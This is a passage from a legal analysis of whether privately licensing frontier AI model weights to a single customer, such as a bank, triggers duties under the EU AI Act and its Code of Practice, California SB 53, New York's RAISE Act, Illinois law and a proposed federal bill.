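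*Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines the related case of a developer using its own model. Apollo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use. One argument against coverage is that Article 2 refers to "putting into service" only for systems, so using a model internally might not trigger the Act. Apollo finds this unpersuasive, because companies normally build their internal models into systems, and recital 97 then treats the model as placed on the market. The same reasoning would make the memo-drafting bank a provider, at least if its model has systemic risk.

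That is probably the better reading, but it depends on a recital rather than an article of the Act. Under the current texts, nobody is clearly the provider of a commissioned model that a client uses only for internal work. Below the systemic-risk threshold, such a model may have no provider with any duties. Above it, the provider must be identified early, because it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that training will pass 10^25 FLOP. The bank and the developer should therefore agree before training starts which of them will notify it.

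## How do EU duties differ between a private licence and a public release?

Below the systemic-risk threshold, a developer that licenses its weights privately has more paperwork than one that publishes them under a genuine open-source licence. Above the threshold, the Act imposes the same duties either way, but in practice the security obligations differ. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, a developer has to protect a privately licensed model for as long as any copy exists, unless it publishes the weights. The Frankfurt model took twenty times the threshold amount of compute, so publishing it wouldn't reduce its developer's paperwork.

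### The duties for each kind of access

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended in 2026, sets four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must write technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and show this on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. It must explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. It must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

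Under Article 54, as published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the Union before they place a model on the market. The representative has to check that the provider has met its duties and keep the technical documentation for ten years. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office. An American developer with a single customer in Frankfurt would need to appoint a representative before delivering the model.

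The provider of a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission under Article 52 and meet four duties under Article 55. The European Commission's General FAQ lists these as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Digital Omnibus did not change the timetable for the duties on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review.

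In the table, "all models" means the duty applies to models below and above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. "Systemic risk only" means it applies to models above the threshold, unless the Commission accepts that a model is an exception, and to smaller models that the Commission designates.

| Duty | Hosted access | Private licence | Public release under a qualifying open-source licence |
|---|---|---|---|
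| Technical documentation for authorities, Art. 53(1)(a) | All models | All models | Systemic risk only |
| Information for companies building on the model, Art. 53(1)(b) | All models | All models | Systemic risk only |
| Copyright policy, Art. 53(1)(c) | All models | All models | All models |
| Public summary of training content, Art. 53(1)(d) | All models | All models | All models |
| EU representative, for non-EU providers, Art. 54 | All models | All models | Systemic risk only |
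| Notifying the Commission, Art. 52 | Systemic risk only | Systemic risk only | Systemic risk only |
| Model evaluation, Art. 55 | Systemic risk only | Systemic risk only | Systemic risk only |
| Risk assessment and mitigation, Art. 55 | Systemic risk only | Systemic risk only | Systemic risk only |
| Reporting serious incidents, Art. 55 | Systemic risk only | Systemic risk only | Systemic risk only |
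| Cybersecurity, Art. 55 | Systemic risk only | Systemic risk only | Systemic risk only, and under the Code only until publication |

The columns for hosted access and private licensing are identical because the duties depend on placing the model on the market, which a developer does in both cases. The right-hand column covers only licences that meet the conditions described below. A developer that publishes weights on stricter terms has the same documentation duties as one that licenses them privately.

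Suppose the developer in the Frankfurt example is based outside the EU and also has a smaller model, trained with 2×10^24 FLOP. If it licenses that model to the bank, it has five duties: the four in Article 53 and the duty to appoint an EU representative. If it publishes the model under a qualifying licence, it only has to have a copyright policy and publish a training summary.

A developer that licenses a model privately to a single customer must still publish a summary of the kinds of content used to train it. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary received formal requests for information in August 2026.

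The bank benefits from some of this paperwork. If it builds a system on the model, the developer must give it documentation. According to the General FAQ, this includes the origin of the training data and how the developer selected it, which the bank can't learn from the weights. Signatories to the Code of Practice must normally supply such documentation within 14 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

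A bank that doesn't get the documentation for a model it licenses can complain to the Commission on a form available since 31 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Complaints can't be anonymous, which may deter a bank that wants to renew its licence. A company that downloads an exempt open-source model can also use the form, but it has no right to documentation.

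### Why a private licence fails the open-source test

The exemption in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) has conditions on the licence, payment and public availability, which the European Commission's guidelines explain. An ordinary private licence meets none of them.

A licence counts as free and open-source only if it lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The Commission gives "you may use the model, but you may not distribute the model" as an example of a disqualifying term, and the Frankfurt contract contains more or less the same restriction. Limiting use to non-commercial purposes also disqualifies a licence, as does adding conditions above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence restricts large commercial users, so it seems to fail as well, even though anyone can read the weights.

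The Commission takes access to mean that anyone interested can obtain the model freely. Developers can still take reasonable safety measures, such as verifying users, provided these don't discriminate unfairly. A developer that licensed its model to one bank and refused everyone else would not be providing access in this sense.

The condition on payment is broader than a ban on charging for the file. A developer also loses the exemption if it gives the model free to academics but charges businesses, or if customers must buy support to get the model. Optional paid support is acceptable. A developer could publish a small model under an open licence, sell the bank help with running it, and keep the exemption. (The Commission disregards payments between microenterprises, but a bank big enough to want its own copy of a model is unlikely to be one.)

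Finally, the weights, the information on the model's architecture and the information on its use must be publicly available. A developer that charged the bank nothing and let it redistribute the model would still fail this condition until somebody published the weights. The provision doesn't specify who must publish them, so if the bank put them online, the developer could arguably claim the exemption from then on.

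A developer may also publish a model openly and sell the bank a better version privately. The Commission's guidelines don't settle whether the private version shares the open model's exemption. The Commission says that selling premium versions alongside an open model doesn't count as monetisation, and it treats a provider's later improvements as part of the same model. Both points could support an exemption. But the exemption requires public availability, and the private version's weights aren't public, which suggests that it doesn't qualify. The careful course is to document the private version.

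The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models can help research and economic growth, and that publishing them already provides much of the transparency that documentation is for. Neither reason applies to a copy in one bank's data centre, where authorities and outside researchers can't see it. Even publishing the weights reveals little about the training data, so the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory for everyone.

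### Systemic risk with a single customer

A model with systemic risk loses the exemption, no matter how open its licence is. The developer might therefore try to show that a model used by one bank poses no such risk.

As quoted in the guidelines, Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread "at scale across the value chain". According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), advanced capabilities aren't enough, and a model must also exhibit systemic risk in this sense. On that view, a developer with a single customer could admit that its model is as capable as any other but argue that it has no reach.

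A provider would probably fail if it argued that a privately licensed model poses no systemic risk because few customers have it. Under the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, the impact can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to things like public security, so limited reach doesn't rule it out. Article 52(2) lets a provider argue that a model poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics", but a customer list is hardly a characteristic of the model, since it can change with the next contract.

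The Commission also rejects arguments that rely on mitigations. In paragraph 40 of the guidelines, it says that a model whose risks the provider has reduced still poses those risks and stays in the category. Selling to one careful customer looks very much like a mitigation, since the Code of Practice lists not publishing the weights at first among its examples of safety measures.

A better argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced. The capability level that counts as most advanced isn't fixed, and the Commission expects it to rise as models improve. The Commission will consider benchmark results and how far the model exceeds the compute threshold. The Frankfurt developer's model is at twenty times the threshold, so its benchmark results would have to be very poor for the argument to be convincing. The guidelines also describe submitting this argument with the notification,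 so the procedure is less clear for a developer whose model falls behind two years later.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter want fewer models in the category. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier to contest. None of their proposals would exempt a model because it has few customers.

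Reach matters more for models below the compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that compute is only one of several ways to identify a model with systemic risk. The Commission can designate a smaller model using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the training data and the number of users. A smaller model with wide reach can therefore fall into this category, and a model above the threshold stays in it even if its reach is narrow.

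A small model with one licensee would have only one business user, but it might still have many end users. *Recital 111* mentions both counts. A bank, for example, can use its copy to run an assistant with a million users, as BNP Paribas's Hello bank! may have done. Recital 111 also allows future thresholds to take into account how a provider will place a model on the market. The European Commission could use that to treat private licences more leniently, but it hasn't done so.

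### The Code of Practice and the Model Report

Article 55 is brief, and most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The signatories include most of the vendors behind the on-premises deals described earlier. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta had not signed any of the code as of late July, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

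Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 also applies to providers that don't sign. Under the guidelines, they must show compliance in other ways, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. They can also expect more requests for information.

Assuming the Frankfurt developer has signed, its work starts long before delivery. Once it notifies the Commission that training will pass the threshold, the safety chapter gives it four weeks to complete final internal approval of a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risks. That approval must also come at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

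The developer must then complete a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market. The assessment must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer whose only customer is a bank must still test the model for biological weapons risks. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. According to the chapter, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

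The developer must send the AI Office a Model Report setting out the results by the time it places the model on the market. For the Frankfurt developer, that may mean by the time it signs the licence. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, provided the developer sends an interim version without delay explaining why the risks are acceptable.

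Having one customer does affect the report's content. The developer must describe the model's expected use and its assumptions about the systems that customers will build, and in this case it can name one bank with a few known purposes. Under the chapter, risk can increase with a model's reach, the developer's distribution strategy is a possible source of risk, and scrutiny should be proportionate. So the report on the bank's model could reasonably cover mass manipulation, for example, more briefly than a report on a public chatbot would.

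Other parts become harder to meet, because the bank can switch off any filter that runs on its own servers. The chapter requires safety measures that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A report that relied on the developer's filters would therefore be inadequate for the bank's copy.

A developer that first offered hosted access may need to update its report when it licenses a copy of the model. The chapter requires an update when the developer's reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold, for example because the way customers use the model has materially changed. If those reasons included the developer's ability to monitor and stop misuse, they no longer hold once the bank has its copy. The chapter sets a firm deadline only for deliberate changes to the model itself, which must wait until the update is done. For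 a change in distribution alone, the developer must complete the update within a reasonable time, though it would be odd to deliver the weights before assessing the consequences.

The Model Report is confidential, and signatories publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A developer that licenses its weights privately to one customer can fairly argue that the public doesn't need a summary, but a developer about to publish its weights would find that hard to argue.

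### Protecting a copy on the bank's servers

Commitment 6, on security, is the most awkward part of the chapter for private licensing. Signatories must protect a model until its weights are "publicly available for download or securely deleted". Delivering the weights to a bank meets neither condition, so the developer must keep protecting the model even though there is now a copy in a building it doesn't control.

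The European Commission's chapter exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model with publicly downloadable weights. Strong open-weight models now appear every few months, so the Frankfurt developer's commitment might end because a competitor publishes the weights of a more capable model, even if the developer's own model and the bank's copy stay the same.

The detailed measures in Appendix 4.2 cover "unreleased" weights, a term the glossary does not define. It more likely means unpublished, although a developer could argue that it released the weights by handing them to a customer. The appendix implements Commitment 6, which continues until publication or deletion, and the chapter says that signatories should interpret it in light of its purpose. Treating delivery as release would remove the protection just when a new copy comes into existence. The Future of Life Institute's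 overview likewise describes the protections as lasting until a model is "publicly released or decommissioned".

The appendix requires the developer to account for all copies "across all devices and locations" through a secure internal registry. The developer can list the bank's machines, but it will miss backups and test copies unless the bank reports them. The contract could require the bank to keep its own list and send it to the developer regularly.

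Encrypting the weights during delivery is straightforward. Once the bank has them, the developer must make sure that they stay encrypted in storage, with the keys on a dedicated security chip, and that the bank decrypts them only into temporary memory while running the model. The bank can do this if it chooses to, but the developer would need evidence that it does, such as an audit report.

Copying is harder to control. The appendix calls for access controls on every device that stores the weights and alerts when anyone copies them to an "unmanaged" device. The bank manages its own devices, so the alerts would go to its security team, and the developer would learn of a problem only if the bank reported it. The chapter's background checks cover "employees and contractors", which doesn't obviously include a customer's employees, such as the bank administrators who may be able to read the weights.

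Confidential computing, the hardware protection that Google offers for Gemini on isolated machines, would solve much of this. The chapter requires it "as appropriate". But a bank that accepts a sealed model loses some of its freedom to inspect and alter the model, and that freedom is what makes a full copy attractive. If the contract promises the bank a readable file, the developer has to rely on the bank's controls.

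Under Measure 6.2, a signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, for example because of its "organisational context", but must justify the choice in the Model Report. Most of the objectives are to prevent something, such as unauthorised copying, so a contract clause alone seems insufficient. Combining access controls at the bank with regular audits and an up-to-date list of copies would be much easier to justify.

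Commitment 6 covers "their models and their physical infrastructure". The bank's servers aren't the developer's infrastructure, but the copy on them is still the developer's model. At a minimum, the developer must plan for insiders and for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A large bank may already defend itself against such attackers, but a small firm running the model on a few rented machines probably doesn't. The developer would struggle to explain to the AI Office why it had delivered the weights to such a firm.

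### Monitoring a model that someone else runs

Measure 3.5 of the chapter requires signatories to monitor a model after it goes on the market. It imposes nothing on licensees, who aren't parties to the Code. A developer has to monitor its own systems that contain the model, but in Frankfurt the bank built the system. The chapter's examples of monitoring methods include collecting user feedback, analysing logs in a way that protects privacy, and gathering information on breaches of the model's use restrictions. Using any of these at the bank requires its cooperation. The chapter's recitals recognise the importance of working with licensees and mention agreements to share information, so the licence is the place to arrange that cooperation.

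The same measure requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safety measures. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, and it can't block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. Models that are no riskier than one the developer has already assessed and reported are exempt, but having few customers doesn't exempt a model. The evaluators need not receive the weights, since they could work through an interface. Even so, the bank's private model would have some outside users who could write about it, which a customer paying for exclusivity may not expect.

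If monitoring shows that the risks are no longer acceptable, the developer must act, and the options in Measure 4.2 include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Recalling published weights is practically impossible, but recalling one bank's copy is feasible if the contract lets the developer demand deletion and verify it.

The developer must also report any theft of the bank's copy, a duty that would end if it published the weights. The European Commission considers the theft of weights a serious incident under Article 55, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. Signatories must report it within five days of becoming aware that their model was involved. The developer may not learn of a theft from the bank's servers until the bank reports it, so the licence should require the bank to report a suspected breach immediately.

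## Do California and New York count a private licence as deployment?

Under both states' frontier AI laws, a developer that gives its weights to one customer has deployed the model and must publish a report on it by then. By contrast, the Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice is confidential.

California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no rule for models deployed earlier, so a delivery of weights in December 2026 presumably needs only California's report. New York's continuing duties, such as reporting incidents, would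 still begin in January 2027.

### One third party is enough

California and New York both define deploying a frontier model as making it available "to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The wording is identical in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the Californian act, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026).

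California's definition of deployment uses the singular "a third party", so one recipient is enough. Unlike the EU's definition, it doesn't require a commercial activity, so giving a charity a free copy of the model would also be deployment.

Any one of the four purposes is enough, and the Frankfurt licence serves all of them. The bank will run the model, fine-tune it, copy it onto backup machines and connect it to a document archive. Most chatbot customers can only use a model. Since people modify and copy files, the definition fits a transfer of weights at least as well as it fits hosted access.

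A developer could argue that legislators had public launches in mind. The best evidence is the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), which describes a transparency report for each "released" model and explains that the reports cover only models that "have been released". But the committee also writes of reports at the time of "deploying" a model, apparently meaning the same thing, and repeats the statutory definition without comment. Courts normally follow a statutory definition over loose wording in an analysis.

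New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It probably covers the Frankfurt bank's model if staff in the bank's New York office use it, and more clearly if the bank installs a copy there. SB 53 has no such clause, so it is less certain how far it binds a developer whose only link to California is a customer's San Francisco office.

### Earlier wording

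Both states considered other definitions first, and a licence to a bank would have counted under those as well.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have placed duties on developers before they made a model available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use". A paid licence to a bank is commercial, even if it is private. A free copy for a charity's internal work might have been neither commercial nor public, so SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 on this point.

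SB 1047 also classed an unmodified copy of a model as a "derivative", so its duties extended to the copy on the customer's machines. One duty was to be able to shut the model down, but this applied only to copies that the developer controlled. It probably would not have applied to the bank's copy, because the bank controls it.

The original print of the New York State Senate's bill *A. 6453* defined deploying as using a frontier model or making it "foreseeably available to one or more third parties", with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance. A developer that ran a model only for its own staff would have deployed it under that definition. The legislature passed a later print in 2025 and replaced the whole article in 2026. Under the current text, internal use is not deployment, although large developers must report on its risks separately.

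The original print would also have let a developer transfer its legal role as developer to a buyer that acquired all the intellectual property rights in the model, including the right to resell it. The Frankfurt bank would not have qualified because it can't resell anything. The current laws have no such rule and define a frontier developer as a person that trained the model or began to. It therefore seems that a company that sells a model outright remains its frontier developer and that the buyer does not become one.

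Whether a private licence counts as deployment mattered more under SB 1047 and the original version of New York's bill. Both would have barred developers from supplying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The current laws contain no such ban, so a developer that deploys a model mainly has to publish information about it.

### Trials

Under both laws, a developer doesn't deploy a model by giving someone access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. This exception plainly covers outside safety testers and contractors who help with training.

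A bank that tries out a finished model for a month before buying is a harder case. The bank is evaluating the model in the ordinary sense, and neither law limits the exclusion to safety evaluations. The developer therefore has a better argument for exclusion than under the EU AI Act, where the comparable exception covers unfinished models. But evaluation has to be the primary purpose. If the bank starts using the trial copy for its daily work, the exclusion no longer applies and the report is already overdue. A careful developer would limit the trial to testing, set an end date and have the report ready before then.

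The word "developing" is unlikely to cover the bank's own fine-tuning. Modification is one of the four purposes that make a transfer a deployment, and including it in the definition would have almost no effect if every customer that modified a model counted as developing it.

### Companies in the same group

Neither law defines "third party", so it is unclear whether a developer deploys a model by sending the weights to its own subsidiary. Both define an "affiliate" as a person that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, but they use the term only to calculate revenue.

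The wording could support either answer on whether a wholly owned subsidiary is a third party. Legislators wrote "together with its affiliates" where they wanted to treat a group as one, but left it out of the definition of deploying, which suggests that a subsidiary could be a third party. But New York's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which suggests that a parent and its subsidiary might be a single party. Few people would call a wholly owned subsidiary a third party in everyday speech, either.

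If the subsidiary isn't a third party, its use of the model is presumably internal. A large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must then send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. The state would therefore still receive information, but it keeps these summaries confidential, so the public would lose the report.

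If a bank controlled a small developer, the bank's revenue would count towards the $500 million threshold, so the developer would almost certainly qualify as large.

### Second customers and custom versions

Supplying a model to any third party is deployment, but only some deployments require a report. A developer must publish one when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A developer that published its report when it began offering hosted access doesn't need another to license the same weights to a bank.

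This is a weakness in the laws, because giving a customer the weights can change the risks far more than adding another user to a chatbot. A further duty on large developers helps. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model. The laws don't limit this review to the first deployment.

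The same problem arises if the private licence comes first. A developer could license its weights to the Frankfurt bank, publish the report, and put them online for everyone a year later. The model would no longer be new, and the weights might be unchanged, so the wording doesn't seem to require a second report.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill now in the U.S. House of Representatives, would treat a significant change in how a developer deploys a model as a substantial modification if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. One of its examples is "releasing a model weight". It isn't clear whether delivering weights to one bank would count as "releasing" them, but a significant change in deployment could qualify without matching the example.

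The developer might instead fine-tune a special version for the bank. Neither state law defines "substantially modified". A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report, so it sets its own test and must then follow it. A version trained on the bank's terminology would probably not count as substantially modified, but one with much stronger hacking abilities probably should. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may have no test to hold them to.

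If the bank does the fine-tuning itself, neither company has to report on the modified model. The developer hasn't supplied it to anyone, and the bank isn't a frontier developer, as explained below.

### What one private deal makes public

The two laws require the same report. The developer can publish it as part of a longer document, such as the system card many developers already issue with a new model.

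| The report must contain | Who must include it | In the Frankfurt example |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's website and a way for people to contact it | Every frontier developer | Nothing sensitive |
| The model's release date | Every frontier developer | Probably the delivery date |
| Supported languages and types of output | Every frontier developer | Basic facts about a model the public can't use |
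| Intended uses | Every frontier developer | Possibly a hint about the customer's industry |
| Generally applicable restrictions on use | Every frontier developer | Perhaps nothing, if the restrictions are specific to the bank's contract |
| Summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Large frontier developers | The most revealing part |
| How far outside evaluators took part | Large frontier developers | Few or no names needed |
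| Other steps taken under the developer's framework | Large frontier developers | Possibly the security arrangements |

The list doesn't include the customer's name, the price or the amount of training compute. However, competitors will learn that the model exists and, if they know the legal definition of deployment, that somebody outside the company has it. A developer therefore can't supply a model to one bank without announcing it.

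Developers may redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years.

The bank's trade secrets are not grounds for redaction, although the developer might argue that its own customer list is a trade secret. A confidentiality clause in the licence isn't a ground either, because a contract is not a law. The developer also couldn't reasonably redact the whole report, because the laws allow only necessary redactions and require the developer to publish the report "clearly and conspicuously".

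Unlike the state laws, the federal bill has an exception for some confidential deployments. A developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations "for reasons of security or national security" could send its report to the Commerce Department and postpone publication until it deploys the model without those obligations. The drafters seem to have assumed that a confidential deployment would otherwise require a public report. The exception would probably not cover a licence to a bank that only wanted to keep its plans from competitors.

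### Are the bank's weights still "unreleased"?

A large developer's framework must also cover how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". Both laws use the phrase "unreleased model weights" without defining it. If delivering the weights to the bank counts as releasing them, this duty ends at delivery.

A developer must publish the transparency report when it deploys a model, and the report must give the model's "release date". This suggests that "release" and "deploy" mean the same thing, and the Assembly committee used them interchangeably.

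But a developer also deploys a model when it opens a chatbot to customers. If deployment released the weights, the laws would stop protecting the weights of every hosted model as soon as it went on sale, which legislators almost certainly did not want. It makes more sense to distinguish the model from its weights. A developer can release a model through an interface without releasing the weights, which remain unreleased until the public can get them. On this reading, a copy that one bank holds under a confidentiality clause still needs protection.

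SB 53 also directs courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, which favours the protective reading. The matching clause of the FRONTIER Act refers to "nonpublic" rather than "unreleased" weights. The change looks more like a clarification, though one could argue that the drafters made it because "unreleased" meant something else.

The Frankfurt developer's framework should therefore cover the copy at the bank. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the laws don't prescribe particular measures, so a developer could meet this requirement by describing the audits and access controls in its licence. New York could settle the question by regulation, because the amended act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services adopt implementing rules.

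If someone steals the weights from the bank, the developer must report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury" or qualifies on another ground, such as harm from a catastrophic risk. The EU's reporting duty is broader, and the theft alone would trigger it. According to the committee's analysis, late amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm.

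California gives the developer 15 days to report a qualifying incident after discovering it. New York gives the developer 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Both states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The licence should therefore give the bank much less than 72 hours to report a breach.

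### Does fine-tuning make the bank a frontier developer?

The bank in the example uses 5×10^24 FLOP for fine-tuning, which is 5% of the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. The bank doesn't become a frontier developer, although the laws' wording needs careful reading on this point.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including both the original training run and later fine-tuning. The bank's modified version took 2.05×10^26 operations in total, so it could count as a frontier model. If everyone who helped train such a model were a frontier developer, the bank would be one too.

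The bank does not meet the definition of a frontier developer, which covers a person that trained a frontier model, or began to, and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The bank itself used only 5×10^24 operations, and the original developer used the other 2×10^26. To qualify, the bank would have to use twenty times as much. On the European Commission's assumptions about NVIDIA H100 chips, that would take 1,000 chips more than six years.

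The same work could make the bank a provider in the EU if it didn't know the original training compute and couldn't estimate it, but under the state laws the bank's knowledge makes no difference. SB 1047 would not have covered the bank either, because its fine-tuning threshold was 3×10^25 operations and a cost of more than $10 million.

The bank doesn't take on duties by using the model, either. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the RAISE Act doesn't regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class. The bank could offer its customers an assistant built on the model without publishing a transparency report, although other laws might apply to the assistant.

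### New York's register and the penalties

New York adds a registration requirement that SB 53 lacks. Under section 1428, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's running costs.

Public.Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure* gives the full section. The statement must list the developer's trading names, its main address and its New York offices, its principal owners and three contacts. Principal owners are those who hold 5% or more of a privately held company, or have done so in the past five years, and those who hold 50% or more of a publicly traded one. The developer renews the statement every two years, or earlier if the information changes materially or ownership of the model is transferred. A licence doesn't transfer ownership, so signing one with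 the Frankfurt bank would not require an early renewal.

The office publishes a list of developers that have filed. A large developer would appear on it even if its only customer with a New York office were one bank.

The penalty clause is badly drafted. It allows a fine of $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid assessments, against "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure. The act doesn't define a large frontier model, and the bank operates the model, so the clause could be read to cover the bank. The bank is probably not liable, because the clause refers to a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. The bank could still ask the developer to confirm in the licence that it has filed its disclosure.

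For the other duties, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties cover a missing or defective report, an unreported incident, a misleading statement and a failure to follow the developer's own framework. They are small for a company that can afford to train a model with 2×10^26 FLOP, and far below the EU's maximum fine. Legislators in both states cut the maximums during negotiations, from $10 million in California and, according to AI Law Wiki, from $10 million and $30 million in New York.

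These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A company that trained a frontier model but had revenue below $500 million must still publish the basic report when it licenses the weights to a bank, though neither law imposes a civil penalty if it doesn't.

### Illinois

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, a requirement that neither California nor New York has.

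Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York. The Senate's version of the bill, from the Illinois General Assembly, defines "deploy" the same way, so a private licence counts as deployment there too. Its exclusion is slightly wider, because it covers access given mainly for "researching" a model as well as for developing or evaluating it. Lending weights to a university laboratory to study how the model works would clearly be excluded under that wording, but in California and New York the developer would have to argue that the study was a form of evaluation.

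Other states may follow. Utah representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill on safety protocols and incident reports earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it next session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

### Federal preemption

Congress can override (preempt) state laws, but as of early December 2026 it had not overridden these. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

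The Trump administration has tried other ways to override state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to act, saying states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already preempts conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. A developer that relied on them to skip its California report would be taking a considerable risk.

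The FRONTIER Act is a more serious threat to the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no step after its referral to committee that day. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as examples of what the clause targets, so the word "new" does not appear to exempt laws already in force.

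Trahan has since revised the bill. The summary she published on 19 November includes "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law does would remain in force. The full text was not yet public at the end of November. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one, when Democrats will control both the House and Senate.

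Either version would probably leave the classification of a private licence unchanged. The July text defines "deploy" almost exactly as the states do, but adds that the developer must make the model available "in interstate or foreign commerce", which would easily cover a delivery from an American developer to Frankfurt. It would also fine frontier developers of every size up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued. A small developer that licensed its weights privately and published nothing would therefore face a fine that neither California nor New York can impose.

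## Which laws apply only when a model is offered to the public?

Some laws on generative AI apply only once the public can use a system. A licence to one bank probably falls outside two such laws in California and one in China. This is an advantage over the state frontier laws, where supplying a model to a single third party is enough to trigger duties. But if the bank builds a public product on the model, most of the public-use laws' duties apply, mainly to the bank.

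| Law | Main duty | The bank uses the model internally | The bank opens a product to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 (California) | Publish a summary of the training data | Probably no duty | The bank documents its own training data, and the developer may have to document the rest |
| AI Transparency Act (California) | Put hidden labels in AI-made images, video and audio, and offer a free tool to read them | No duty, unless the developer also runs a public system | The bank labels any such content |
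| Interim Measures (China) | Control content, handle complaints and, for some services, pass a security assessment | No duty | The bank becomes a service provider |

### Training data in California

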